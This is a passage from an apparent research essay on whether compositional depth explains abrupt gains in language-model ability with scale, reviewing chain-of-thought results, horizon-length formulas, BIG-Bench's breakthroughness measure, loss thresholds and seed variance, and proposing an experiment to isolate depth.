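The same approach shows how far written steps move the GSM8K curve. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that they helped the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling it up to 540 billion did. A straight line between the scores at 8 and 62 billion implies that a model with about 29 billion parameters, writing its steps, would match the 540-billion-parameter model's score without them, despite being about 18 times smaller. At 8 billion parameters, however, writing steps did not let the model match a larger one's direct score. Written steps therefore steepened the curve as well as shifting it, raising its slope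 from 0.12–0.14 to 0.35–0.48.

Written steps made PaLM's improvement on GSM8K steeper, but not abrupt. With them, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by 27 from 62 to 540 billion, which are nearly equal gains for nearly equal multiples of size.

A large benefit from written steps doesn't prove that a task is deep. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several words, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". No letter depends on another, yet PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 7.6% when it answered directly and 99% with written steps. The examples in the prompt used two words, but PaLM was also tested on longer lists. From 62 to 540 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 60% to 95% on three words and from 13% to 63% on four. The double-log slopes are 1.05 and 0.68, so accuracy on the longer list improved later but no more steeply.

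#### Other tasks from 2022

In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues studied whether chain-of-thought could solve BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of especially difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) list several models' average scores on these tasks in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*. Chain-of-thought raised the score of OpenAI's Codex, which they presume has at least 175 billion parameters, from 56.6% to 73.9%, and that of a 60-billion-parameter PaLM from 37.4% to 43.0%. But it lowered the score of Google's FlanT5 from 47.4% to 41.8% at 11 billion parameters and from 39.9% to 35.8% at 3 billion, and changed the scores of smaller versions by less than two points. The gains appeared only in the largest models, although differences in training between the model families could explain some of this.

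A curve can even rise because written steps make small models worse. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM models with 1 to 540 billion parameters on tasks where larger models had often done worse than smaller ones. With written steps, accuracy on four of the tasks rose steadily with size. On one of them, Redefine, which gives familiar symbols new meanings, written steps raised the largest model's score by only about 6 points, and the curve rose mainly because the smaller models' scores fell. On a test of simple logical deduction, by contrast, models of every size scored nearly 100% with written steps, so accuracy barely changed with size.

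### Training small models to write steps

If small models fail because they can't write out the steps, training them to do so should remove the flat part of the curve. Fu and colleagues tested this on Google's T5 models. They had Codex write 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K training problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the T5 models on these 130,000 examples.

Before chain-of-thought training, T5 models with 0.25, 0.76 and 3 billion parameters scored 1.8%, 0.85% and 0.73%, so small models seemed to lack the ability. Afterwards they scored 14.2%, 16.2% and 20.6%. After the same training, FlanT5, a version of T5 already trained to follow instructions, rose from 13.4% at 0.25 billion parameters to 27.1% at 11 billion. Accuracy grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, and the researchers conclude that chain-of-thought may not be an emergent ability.

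Their results show that the curve was flat because of what small models had learned, rather than a fixed limit on what models of that size could learn. They show less about the rest of the curve, since no T5 or FlanT5 model solved even a third of the problems. The training also reduced FlanT5's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard with written steps to zero or almost zero at every size.

Model size matters again when the written solutions are long. Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, can write thousands of tokens of working. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from training on long solutions and did better with short ones. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that adding even a few long solutions to the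 training data can sharply reduce a small model's performance. *MI-Distillation* (2026), however, reports consistent gains for small models from choosing solutions between the two styles to suit each model.

The product formula suggests one reason for this. At a step success rate of 98%, a model completes a 5-step solution 90% of the time but a 50-step one only 36% of the time. At 99.9%, the figures are 99.5% and 95%. A larger model with this higher rate loses little accuracy by writing more steps, and can gain some if the extra steps catch mistakes. A chart of small and large models could therefore show a jump when they are all trained on long solutions but not when they are all trained on short ones.

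### Horizon length

Once a model can write its steps out, the number it can complete becomes a useful measure of its ability. Suppose it succeeds at each step with probability q, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. It completes H steps with probability q^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

H = ln(s)/ln(q)

| Step success rate (q) | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% | With 90% |
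|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 1,054 |

Raising the step success rate q from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, lifts the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. When q is close to one, ln(q) is close to −(1 − q), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the per-step failure rate, and halving that rate roughly doubles the horizon.

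Sinha and colleagues use this to explain why progress can seem to slow on short tests while models become much better at long tasks. If the 50% horizon starts at one step and keeps doubling, q rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each gain in q is smaller than the one before, even though the horizon doubles each time.

The horizon also makes the curve look less abrupt. Substituting the power-law form of q from the product model, exp(−(c/N)^a), gives

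H = ln(1/s) · (N/c)^a

The horizon then grows as a power of model size, with no threshold. With a = 1 and c = 1 billion parameters, the 50% horizon is about 7 steps for a 10-billion-parameter model and about 69 for a 100-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a 30-step task would still rise from 5% to 74% between those two models. The jump appears because the task's length is fixed and the horizon grows past it.

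#### Long tasks in practice

Real step success rates don't stay constant. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had a 50% horizon of at most 15 turns, which corresponds to an average success rate of no more than about 95.5% per turn. Its first turn was nearly perfect, so a horizon calculated from that turn alone would have been far too long. A constant 99% per turn, for example, would give a horizon of 69 turns.

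The models seem to struggle most with keeping a running total while doing something else. They were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when each was the whole task, so neither operation alone explains the decline. Accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look up each number.

Reasoning models avoided one cause of the decline, in which past mistakes lead to new ones. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all right. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, may have made the Qwen3 models less likely to continue the pattern of earlier text. The test also removed the reasoning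 from earlier turns, and the models did not refer to their previous answers.

Written reasoning made a larger difference when a model had to process several words in one turn. Without it, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models failed at two words per turn, although some of the Qwen3 failures occurred because the models wrote their working in the space reserved for the answer. With it, models of every size succeeded at two words per turn. At ten words per turn, accuracy fell again, and larger models stayed accurate for longer.

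The same team measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could not add up four without written steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, could add up over 100. Among other reasoning models available in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If steps were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540, so they would score 99.99% and 99.8% on a one-step test.

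A sum of many numbers need not be a deep task, though, because a network could in principle add them in parallel. The researchers therefore also tested multiplying a series of two-by-two matrices, which most complexity theorists believe a network of fixed depth can't do for arbitrarily long series. No model could multiply even two matrices without written steps, and all the models did much better with them. On the addition task, taking a majority vote over several direct answers did not match written reasoning even when it used as many tokens, so the benefit came from using the tokens one after another.

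### A jump at the last step

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) attributes a jump in written reasoning to accumulated errors. Its benchmark, HRMCR, has 50 questions about dates and 50 about zodiac signs. In one question, a speaker on Korean Foundation Day in 1993 says their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model has to give the lunar date three days after that birthday. It must recall that the holiday falls on 3 October, work out that the birthday was 1 October, add three days, and convert 4 October to the lunar calendar. GPT-4o compared each response with a worked solution and recorded the first wrong step.

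The paper reports that the 19 models' scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of training compute and then rose sharply. That threshold looks too high, because the rise begins with Qwen2.5-14B, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the paper's formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for that model. With 50 questions of each type, a model that scores zero could still have a true accuracy of up to about 6%.

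The published per-step results allow a more direct test of the explanation. A model's success rate on the last step alone is the share of questions it finished correctly divided by the share on which it was still right before that step.

| Model | Dates: right before last step | Dates: right at end | Dates: last-step success | Zodiac: right before last step | Zodiac: right at end | Zodiac: last-step success |
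|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30% | 4% | 13% | 28% | 12% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 16% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 4% | 13% | 28% | 20% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 24% | 6% | 25% | 32% | 18% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 32% | 80% | 20% | 14% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 28% | 70% | 32% | 32% | 100% |
| o1 | 60% | 34% | 57% | 56% | 56% | 100% |

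If accumulated errors caused the jump, the stronger models should gain a little at every step. On the date questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored eight times as high as Qwen2.5-72B. It reached the last step without an error only 1.3 times as often, but when it did, it completed that step six times as often. Most of the jump therefore comes from one step, converting a date to the lunar calendar. OpenAI's o1-mini reached that step on 16 questions and got all 16 wrong, although it did well on the zodiac questions. This looks more like missing knowledge or a missing method than the effect of earlier errors.

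The zodiac questions fit the paper's explanation somewhat better. Their last step is a simple division, and success on it rose fairly gradually across the Qwen2.5 models, from 0% to 43%, 57% and 71%. Even so, the 72-billion-parameter model was no more likely than the 14-billion-parameter model to reach the last step, but succeeded on it more often. These rates come from only 5 to 14 questions per model, so the exact shape of the rise is uncertain.

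Scores near zero also explain why the paper's straight-line fit failed only at the last step. Nearly all the weaker models scored at or near zero there, so a line through their results could only predict low scores for the stronger models. At the intermediate steps, many of the weaker models scored well above zero, so the line had a slope to extend. The paper's suggestion that smaller steps would reveal linear trends could still be right if calendar conversion consists of several steps, but the paper's data don't break that conversion down.

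### Reasoning models and time horizons

Written reasoning also narrows the compositionality gap, though not always by much. Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed reasoning models up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning and compared them with models of the same generation that answered directly. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI has not disclosed how o4-mini differs from GPT-4o, so written reasoning may not account for the whole improvement between those two models.

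A gap of 18–31% is surprisingly large for models that can write down the intermediate answer, although some of the failures may again come from the models misidentifying the task. On the January 2026 questions, which were in ordinary English, Claude Opus 4.5 made few mistakes when it could reason in writing.

Time horizons let us compare progress with and without written reasoning. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon without written reasoning had doubled every 373 days since 2019, compared with every 182 days for software tasks that models could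 reason through in writing. Over three years, those rates amount to roughly an 8-fold and a 65-fold increase.

The two trends separated after GPT-4, and the researchers attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. This fits the idea that writing steps out removes a limit that grows only slowly, but the comparison is loose. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time without written steps is 167 to 691 days, which includes 182. One trend was also measured mostly on short questions and the other on long programming jobs, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated some of the human times.

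The rate with written steps is uncertain too. METR (2026), the evaluation group that introduced the measure, gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 but notes that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Because both trends run over calendar time, they reflect better training and new designs as well as larger models. They can show that written reasoning has lengthened the tasks models complete, but not how steeply accuracy on a task of fixed depth rises with scale.

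## Depth compared with other predictors of abrupt improvement

Even if depth matters in arithmetic or in questions about films, it may not help predict abrupt improvement on other tasks. If depth were a good predictor, someone could count the dependent steps in each of many varied tasks and identify the ones whose scores will jump. BIG-Bench is well suited to this test because it has more than 200 tasks, and the paper that introduced it also proposed a formula for how abruptly scores rise.

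### BIG-Bench's abruptness score

The paper calls its measure "breakthroughness". If yᵢ is the task score of the i-th model, counting from the smallest, then

B = ±(max y − min y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The sign is positive if the best model is larger than the worst one. The numerator is the total improvement and the denominator is the typical change from one model to the next, so B is large when most of the improvement happens in one or two jumps. A companion measure, "linearity", uses the mean of the squared changes instead of the median.

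The formula uses the order of the models but not their sizes, so a doubling and a 13-fold increase count the same. Its result also depends strongly on how late the improvement occurs. In the earlier example of six models with 0.1 to 300 billion parameters, the two tasks' curves both have a width of 100, but one is shifted to models 100 times larger. The early curve has a B of 5.6 and the late one has a B of 34, although they are equally steep.

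GPT-3's addition scores have the same problem:

| Task | Breakthroughness | Slope on the double-log plot, 13 to 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 33 | More than 2 |
| Three-digit addition | 321 | 0.93 |
| Four-digit addition | 510 | 0.54 |
| Five-digit addition | No finite value | 0.45 |

Breakthroughness rises with the number of digits, while the slope falls. For five digits, breakthroughness is undefined because its formula divides by the typical change between models, which is zero. The measure is high mostly for tasks on which small models score close to zero, so deep tasks would rank highly even if depth only delayed improvement.

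This weakens the best-known evidence for the hypothesis, the BIG-Bench paper's remark that breakthrough tasks often involve several steps or components, whereas tasks that improve gradually tend to rely on knowledge or memorisation. The paper describes the tasks but does not measure the depth of each one, and "components" includes parts that a model can handle in parallel.

Schaeffer and colleagues used breakthroughness to search BIG-Bench for metrics that show emergence. At most five of the 39 metrics preferred by task creators showed any sign of it. The hand-labelled list of emergent abilities involved only four metrics, and more than 92% of the abilities appeared under two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grading. The scoring method therefore looks like a good predictor too. But the 92% figure should be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics.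 If most tasks use them, most emergent abilities would appear under them whether or not the metrics cause the jumps.

### Tasks built from known parts

Another approach is to build composite tasks from simple ones, so that the parts are known. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, did this with 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, about every 20 billion tokens of pretraining, up to a trillion. For each task, they recorded when a model's accuracy first passed a fixed threshold, usually 80%.

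In 54 of 76 composite cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. Ignoring ties, a random order would put the combined task last about a third of the time, so the parts do tend to come first. The three cases where the combined task emerged before both parts all involved the task of giving a first letter. That task uses whole sentences, while the composites mostly start from a single word, so the first-letter task may be harder than the step the composites need.

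The order was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was only about 0.5 when the researchers defined emergence as reaching a set fraction of a model's own best score.

This is decent evidence that composition delays improvement, but not evidence about steepness, because Liu and colleagues deliberately measured the order of improvement rather than its sharpness. The tasks also provide little evidence about longer chains. Only four of the 38 composites chain three operations, all four end by spelling a word backwards, and composites with that operation mostly stayed at zero throughout training. The saved models could still be used to test steepness over training time, though not over model size. Halfway through training, the gap of 20 billion tokens between saved models is an increase of only 4%, which is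 small enough to measure a narrow rise.

The researchers also predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks that the network represents similarly. When they used only simple tasks for the prediction, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points. Composites therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, which is consistent with the separate factor for joining steps needed to explain the multi-hop results.

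#### Does scale help with sequential tasks?

Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, compared two ways of combining tasks. In some, the parts act on separate inputs, so that "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT". In others, both parts act on the same input, so that two marked words, "bell ford", become "FORD BELL". The prompt contained examples of each simple task but none of the combination. These are the exact-match scores for Llama 2:

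| Combined task | Inputs | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word; add one to a number | Separate | 74% | 69% | 97% |
| Put a verb in the past tense; add one to a number | Separate | 32% | 80% | 80% |
| Capitalise and swap two words | Same | 7% | 1% | 37% |
| Add two numbers and capitalise the result | Same | 3% | 23% | 44% |
| Swap two words and put them in the past tense | Same | 0% | 1% | 62% |
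| Swap two words and replace them with their opposites | Same | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two arithmetic operations | Same | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that scale helps when the inputs are separate but generally doesn't when the task is sequential. That is too strong for Llama 2, where three of the five same-input tasks improved substantially at 70 billion parameters. Swapping words and changing their tense looks like a classic emergent ability, going from 0% to 1% to 62% as the models get larger. But in the first Llama family, the same task went from 57% at 7 billion parameters to 34%, 46% and finally 5% at 65 billion. Plotting only one of the families would therefore give the wrong idea about the task.

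Neither separate-input nor same-input tasks have consistently steeper slopes on the double-log plot. Between 13 and 70 billion parameters, the slopes are about 1.5 and 0 for the two separate-input tasks, and about 0.3, 0.9 and 1.3 for the three same-input tasks that improved.

This experiment may also have little to do with depth. A model can capitalise two words and swap them in either order, so neither operation depends on the other. Adding numbers and then capitalising the sum does require one step to follow the other, and Llama 2 improved fairly steadily on that task. A model might also misunderstand the prompt. Given a marked pair of words, GPT-4 swapped them but left in place the asterisks that called for capitals. When the prompt included examples of the combined task, Llama 2's accuracy on capitalising and swapping rose to 96–100% at every size. The low scores therefore reflect difficulty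 in working out an unfamiliar instruction more than difficulty in carrying out two steps.

#### More facts or more steps?

The date questions in *Composition Collapse* involve 2 to 11 facts that the model reliably knows, and failures rise quickly with the number of facts. Yu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions of some of these lengths. The table gives the failure rates, with the results for 7, 9 and 11 facts grouped under 4, 6 and 8.

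| Extra training | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 70% | 79% | 81% |
| On 2, 4 and 6 facts | 0% | 9% | 28% | 72% |
| On 2, 4, 6 and 8 facts | 0% | 8% | 21% | 36% |

The apparent collapse between two facts and four in the first row may partly reflect another difference in difficulty, because the two-fact questions only compare events more than 50 years apart. None of the questions requires a long chain of steps, since a model could look up all the dates at once and then compare them.

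In the other rows, changing the training data but not the number of parameters raised the point where the model starts to fail more than half the time from four facts to eight, and then to beyond eight. Training on one length helped only a little with longer ones.

Written reasoning changes even the ranking of the question types. Putting events in order was the hardest type for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, but with it the model failed only 4% of those questions, while still failing 53% of the ones asking which events came after a given date. Its overall failure rate also no longer rose with the number of facts, at 29% with four facts, 19% with six and 23% with eight. The number of facts may therefore predict failure in one setting but not in another. Because all the models have 7 to 13 billion parameters, these results can't show how steeply performance rises with scale.

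### Accelerating growth on shallow tasks

If depth were the main cause of abrupt improvement, shallow tasks should rarely show it. Hu and colleagues looked for accelerating growth on the double-log plot in eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to infer an unusual rule from four examples. In one task the model must convert 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!, and in another it must copy a list of letters. Neither requires a chain of steps, since each part of the answer comes directly from part of the input.

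Growth accelerated on five of the eight tasks, including those two. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts per question, which left too few points to judge the curve properly. Growth slowed slightly on one of the three, reversing the letters of a word. The researchers suggest that this is because the task takes several steps, consistent with their theorem that multiplying unequal steps slows growth. But a network can copy each letter from its place in the word independently of the others, so letter reversal is a poor example of a deep task.

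Each task had only 20 questions, and the largest model had 2.4 billion parameters, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain. Still, copying a list is about as shallow as a task can be. All eight tasks require the model to find an unfamiliar pattern in its prompt, and that requirement may predict accelerating growth better than the number of steps does.

### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a different kind of predictor. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, performance on four of the twelve benchmarks stayed at chance or near zero until the loss fell to about 2.2. These were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam (C-Eval), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K. Performance improved smoothly from the start on the other eight, which test trivia, reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and understanding what pronouns refer to.

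The number of steps doesn't separate the two groups cleanly. GSM8K problems need several steps, which the models wrote out, but many exam questions mainly test knowledge. The format doesn't separate the groups either. RACE, a reading test, uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, as MMLU does, yet it improved smoothly. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty. That is plausible, but it only helps with prediction if someone can measure difficulty before seeing the curves.

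A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. With a fixed amount of training data, loss follows

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are constants. A task with a loss threshold of η starts to improve at

N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

With α = 0.34, the exponent from the Chinchilla law, halving the loss above L∞ takes a model about 7.7 times as large. Small differences in the loss that tasks require can therefore lead to large differences in the model size at which performance improves.

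Loss thresholds needn't cause steep rises. Performance climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2, so the threshold is a clear example of late improvement that small models don't reveal, but a weaker example of a narrow transition. Reaching the threshold also depends on data as much as on size. Twenty-eight models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, were near chance on the four benchmarks, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters passed the threshold after training on up to 3 trillion tokens. The value of 2.2 isn't meaningful for models with a different tokenizer or different training text.

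The same experiment complicates one argument that the scoring causes the jumps. The jumps in LaMDA's results had disappeared under the Brier score. On MMLU, the Brier score improved before the threshold, but to no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by assigning equal probability to all four options. A model can improve that much by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning any right ones.

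### Chance differences between training runs

Nearly all published scaling curves use one training run per model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, an earlier version of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show that this can mislead. They calculated BIG-Bench's breakthroughness and linearity separately for each random starting point, or seed, of their counting models. For one seed, accuracy jumped as the models grew, and for another it rose almost in a straight line. The task, training data and settings were the same for both, so depth can't explain the difference.

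The reason is that runs split into failures and successes. Suppose the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If a researcher trains one model of each size, there is a 57% chance that the results will jump once from failure to success. In most other cases, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

Averaging over training runs can hide abrupt improvement. When Zhao and colleagues tested addition with 40-digit numbers, slightly longer than any in training, the most common score jumped at one model size. The mean rose more smoothly, although few individual models had intermediate scores. On the counting task, the mean fell over part of the range as networks got wider because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

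They found something similar in larger models. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on a mixture of news articles and exam questions, with 20 seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was exam questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups on MMLU, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With 5% exam questions, most failed, and with more than 20%, all of them beat chance. The two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to reply with one of the options, which doesn't require a long chain of steps. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models beat chance with the 10% mixture, but they also trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so their larger size may not fully explain the improvement.

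#### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that abilities appear at random moments because a network first has to discover which earlier tokens to use. They studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, on short tasks such as completing a repeated series of numbers. Larger models acquired these abilities earlier on average and in more of the runs, but the timing varied widely between seeds. The probability of the right next token also rose suddenly, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the abrupt improvement.

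The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. The researchers took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved model that could do the task and copied them into the previous saved model, which couldn't. This recovered most of the improvement. The model also began to solve different questions of the same type at different times, so its average benchmark score could rise smoothly even if it learned to answer each question suddenly.

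Depth still plays some part in this account. To repeat a sequence, a model needs one attention head that links each token to the one before it and another that uses those links to find what to copy. A task that looks like a single step can therefore require two steps inside the network, so it is hard to assign a depth from the task's wording alone.

Baherwani and colleagues then varied depth directly, in a task where a small network predicts rows of coloured cells. A hidden rule sets each new cell's colour from three neighbouring cells in the row above. Applying the rule several times before showing the next row adds dependent steps. The extra steps mostly made no difference to the plateau, the time before the network makes any progress. Longer rows lengthened the plateau a great deal, and with 512 cells per row the networks learned nothing in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged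 the network's attention towards the right cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 training steps at every row length.

The second task was a version of sparse parity, with a separate set of relevant input bits for each output bit. With 8 input bits, the network could learn any set. With 16, sets of about half the bits were the hardest to learn, and with 32, the network rarely learned anything unless only one bit or all of them were relevant. The amount of text to search and the pattern to find in it thus affected when learning began far more than the number of repeated steps did.

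This is the closest thing here to a direct test of depth, but the length of the plateau measures how long improvement is delayed, not how steep it is. A network may also learn a single rule that covers more cells instead of applying the original rule several times, which would remove the extra depth. When the network had to work out which of 64 rules applied, more repetitions increased the advantage of networks with more layers, so depth did matter for later learning.

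### An experiment that would isolate depth

None of these studies holds everything but depth fixed while model size varies. An experiment that did so wouldn't need very large models. It could use an invented operation, defined by a random table that assigns one of 50 symbols to every ordered pair of those symbols. The models would learn the table's 2,500 entries in training and then combine eight symbols by applying the operation seven times.

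The seven operations can form chains of different lengths. If the symbols are combined in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, four operations can happen at once, then two, then one, so the depth is three. If each result is combined with the next symbol in line, the depth is seven. Both versions use eight symbols and seven table entries and have a one-symbol answer. Because the table is random, the most obvious shortcut, regrouping the operations, would generally give a wrong answer. Writing the operations as seven short equations in random order would also give both versions a similar layout.

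The researchers would measure q, the step success rate, by asking for single operations with the correct inputs. If errors are independent, the product formula then predicts an accuracy of q⁷ at either depth. Any gap between the two versions would come from something the formula leaves out. It is convenient to write this as

R = ln A / (7 ln q)

where A is accuracy on the full task, after a small correction for the 2% of answers that a model could guess. On the double-log plot, the curve's height is

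ln(−ln A) = ln R + ln 7 + ln(−ln q)

If R is 1, the product formula is right. If R is larger but stays constant as models grow, depth makes the task harder without changing how accuracy depends on q. If R falls with model size, accuracy improves faster than the product formula predicts. For example, as q rises from 90% to 99%, accuracy goes from 48% to 93% when R is 1, and from 11% to 81% when R stays at 3. If R falls from 3 to 1 over that range, accuracy goes from 11% to 93%.

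The rest is mainly a matter of having enough models and questions:

- Twelve sizes between 10 million and 1 billion parameters would put each model about 1.5 times above the last, close enough to measure a width of 5 or more reasonably well.
- Ten seeds per size would give the share of successful runs with a standard error of about 16 percentage points when half of them succeed. Forty seeds at the sizes where accuracy is rising would halve that.
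- With 2,500 questions at each depth, the standard error on an accuracy of 10% would be 0.6 points for any one model.
- All models would see short and long chains in the same proportions, since training on a given length can matter more than size.

As with GPT-3's sums, slopes should be compared at equal accuracy, not equal model size. The comparison should include both individual runs and averages, and both the probability of the correct symbol and exact match.

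Larger models usually have more layers, so a second series should keep the number of layers fixed and increase only the width. If the seven-step curve is steeper in the first series but not in the second, the extra layers are probably responsible. If it is steeper in both, compositional depth must make improvement more abrupt in some other way. A further check would be to let the models write out each intermediate symbol. If the gap between the three-step and seven-step versions came from having to finish the whole chain before answering, it should then nearly disappear.
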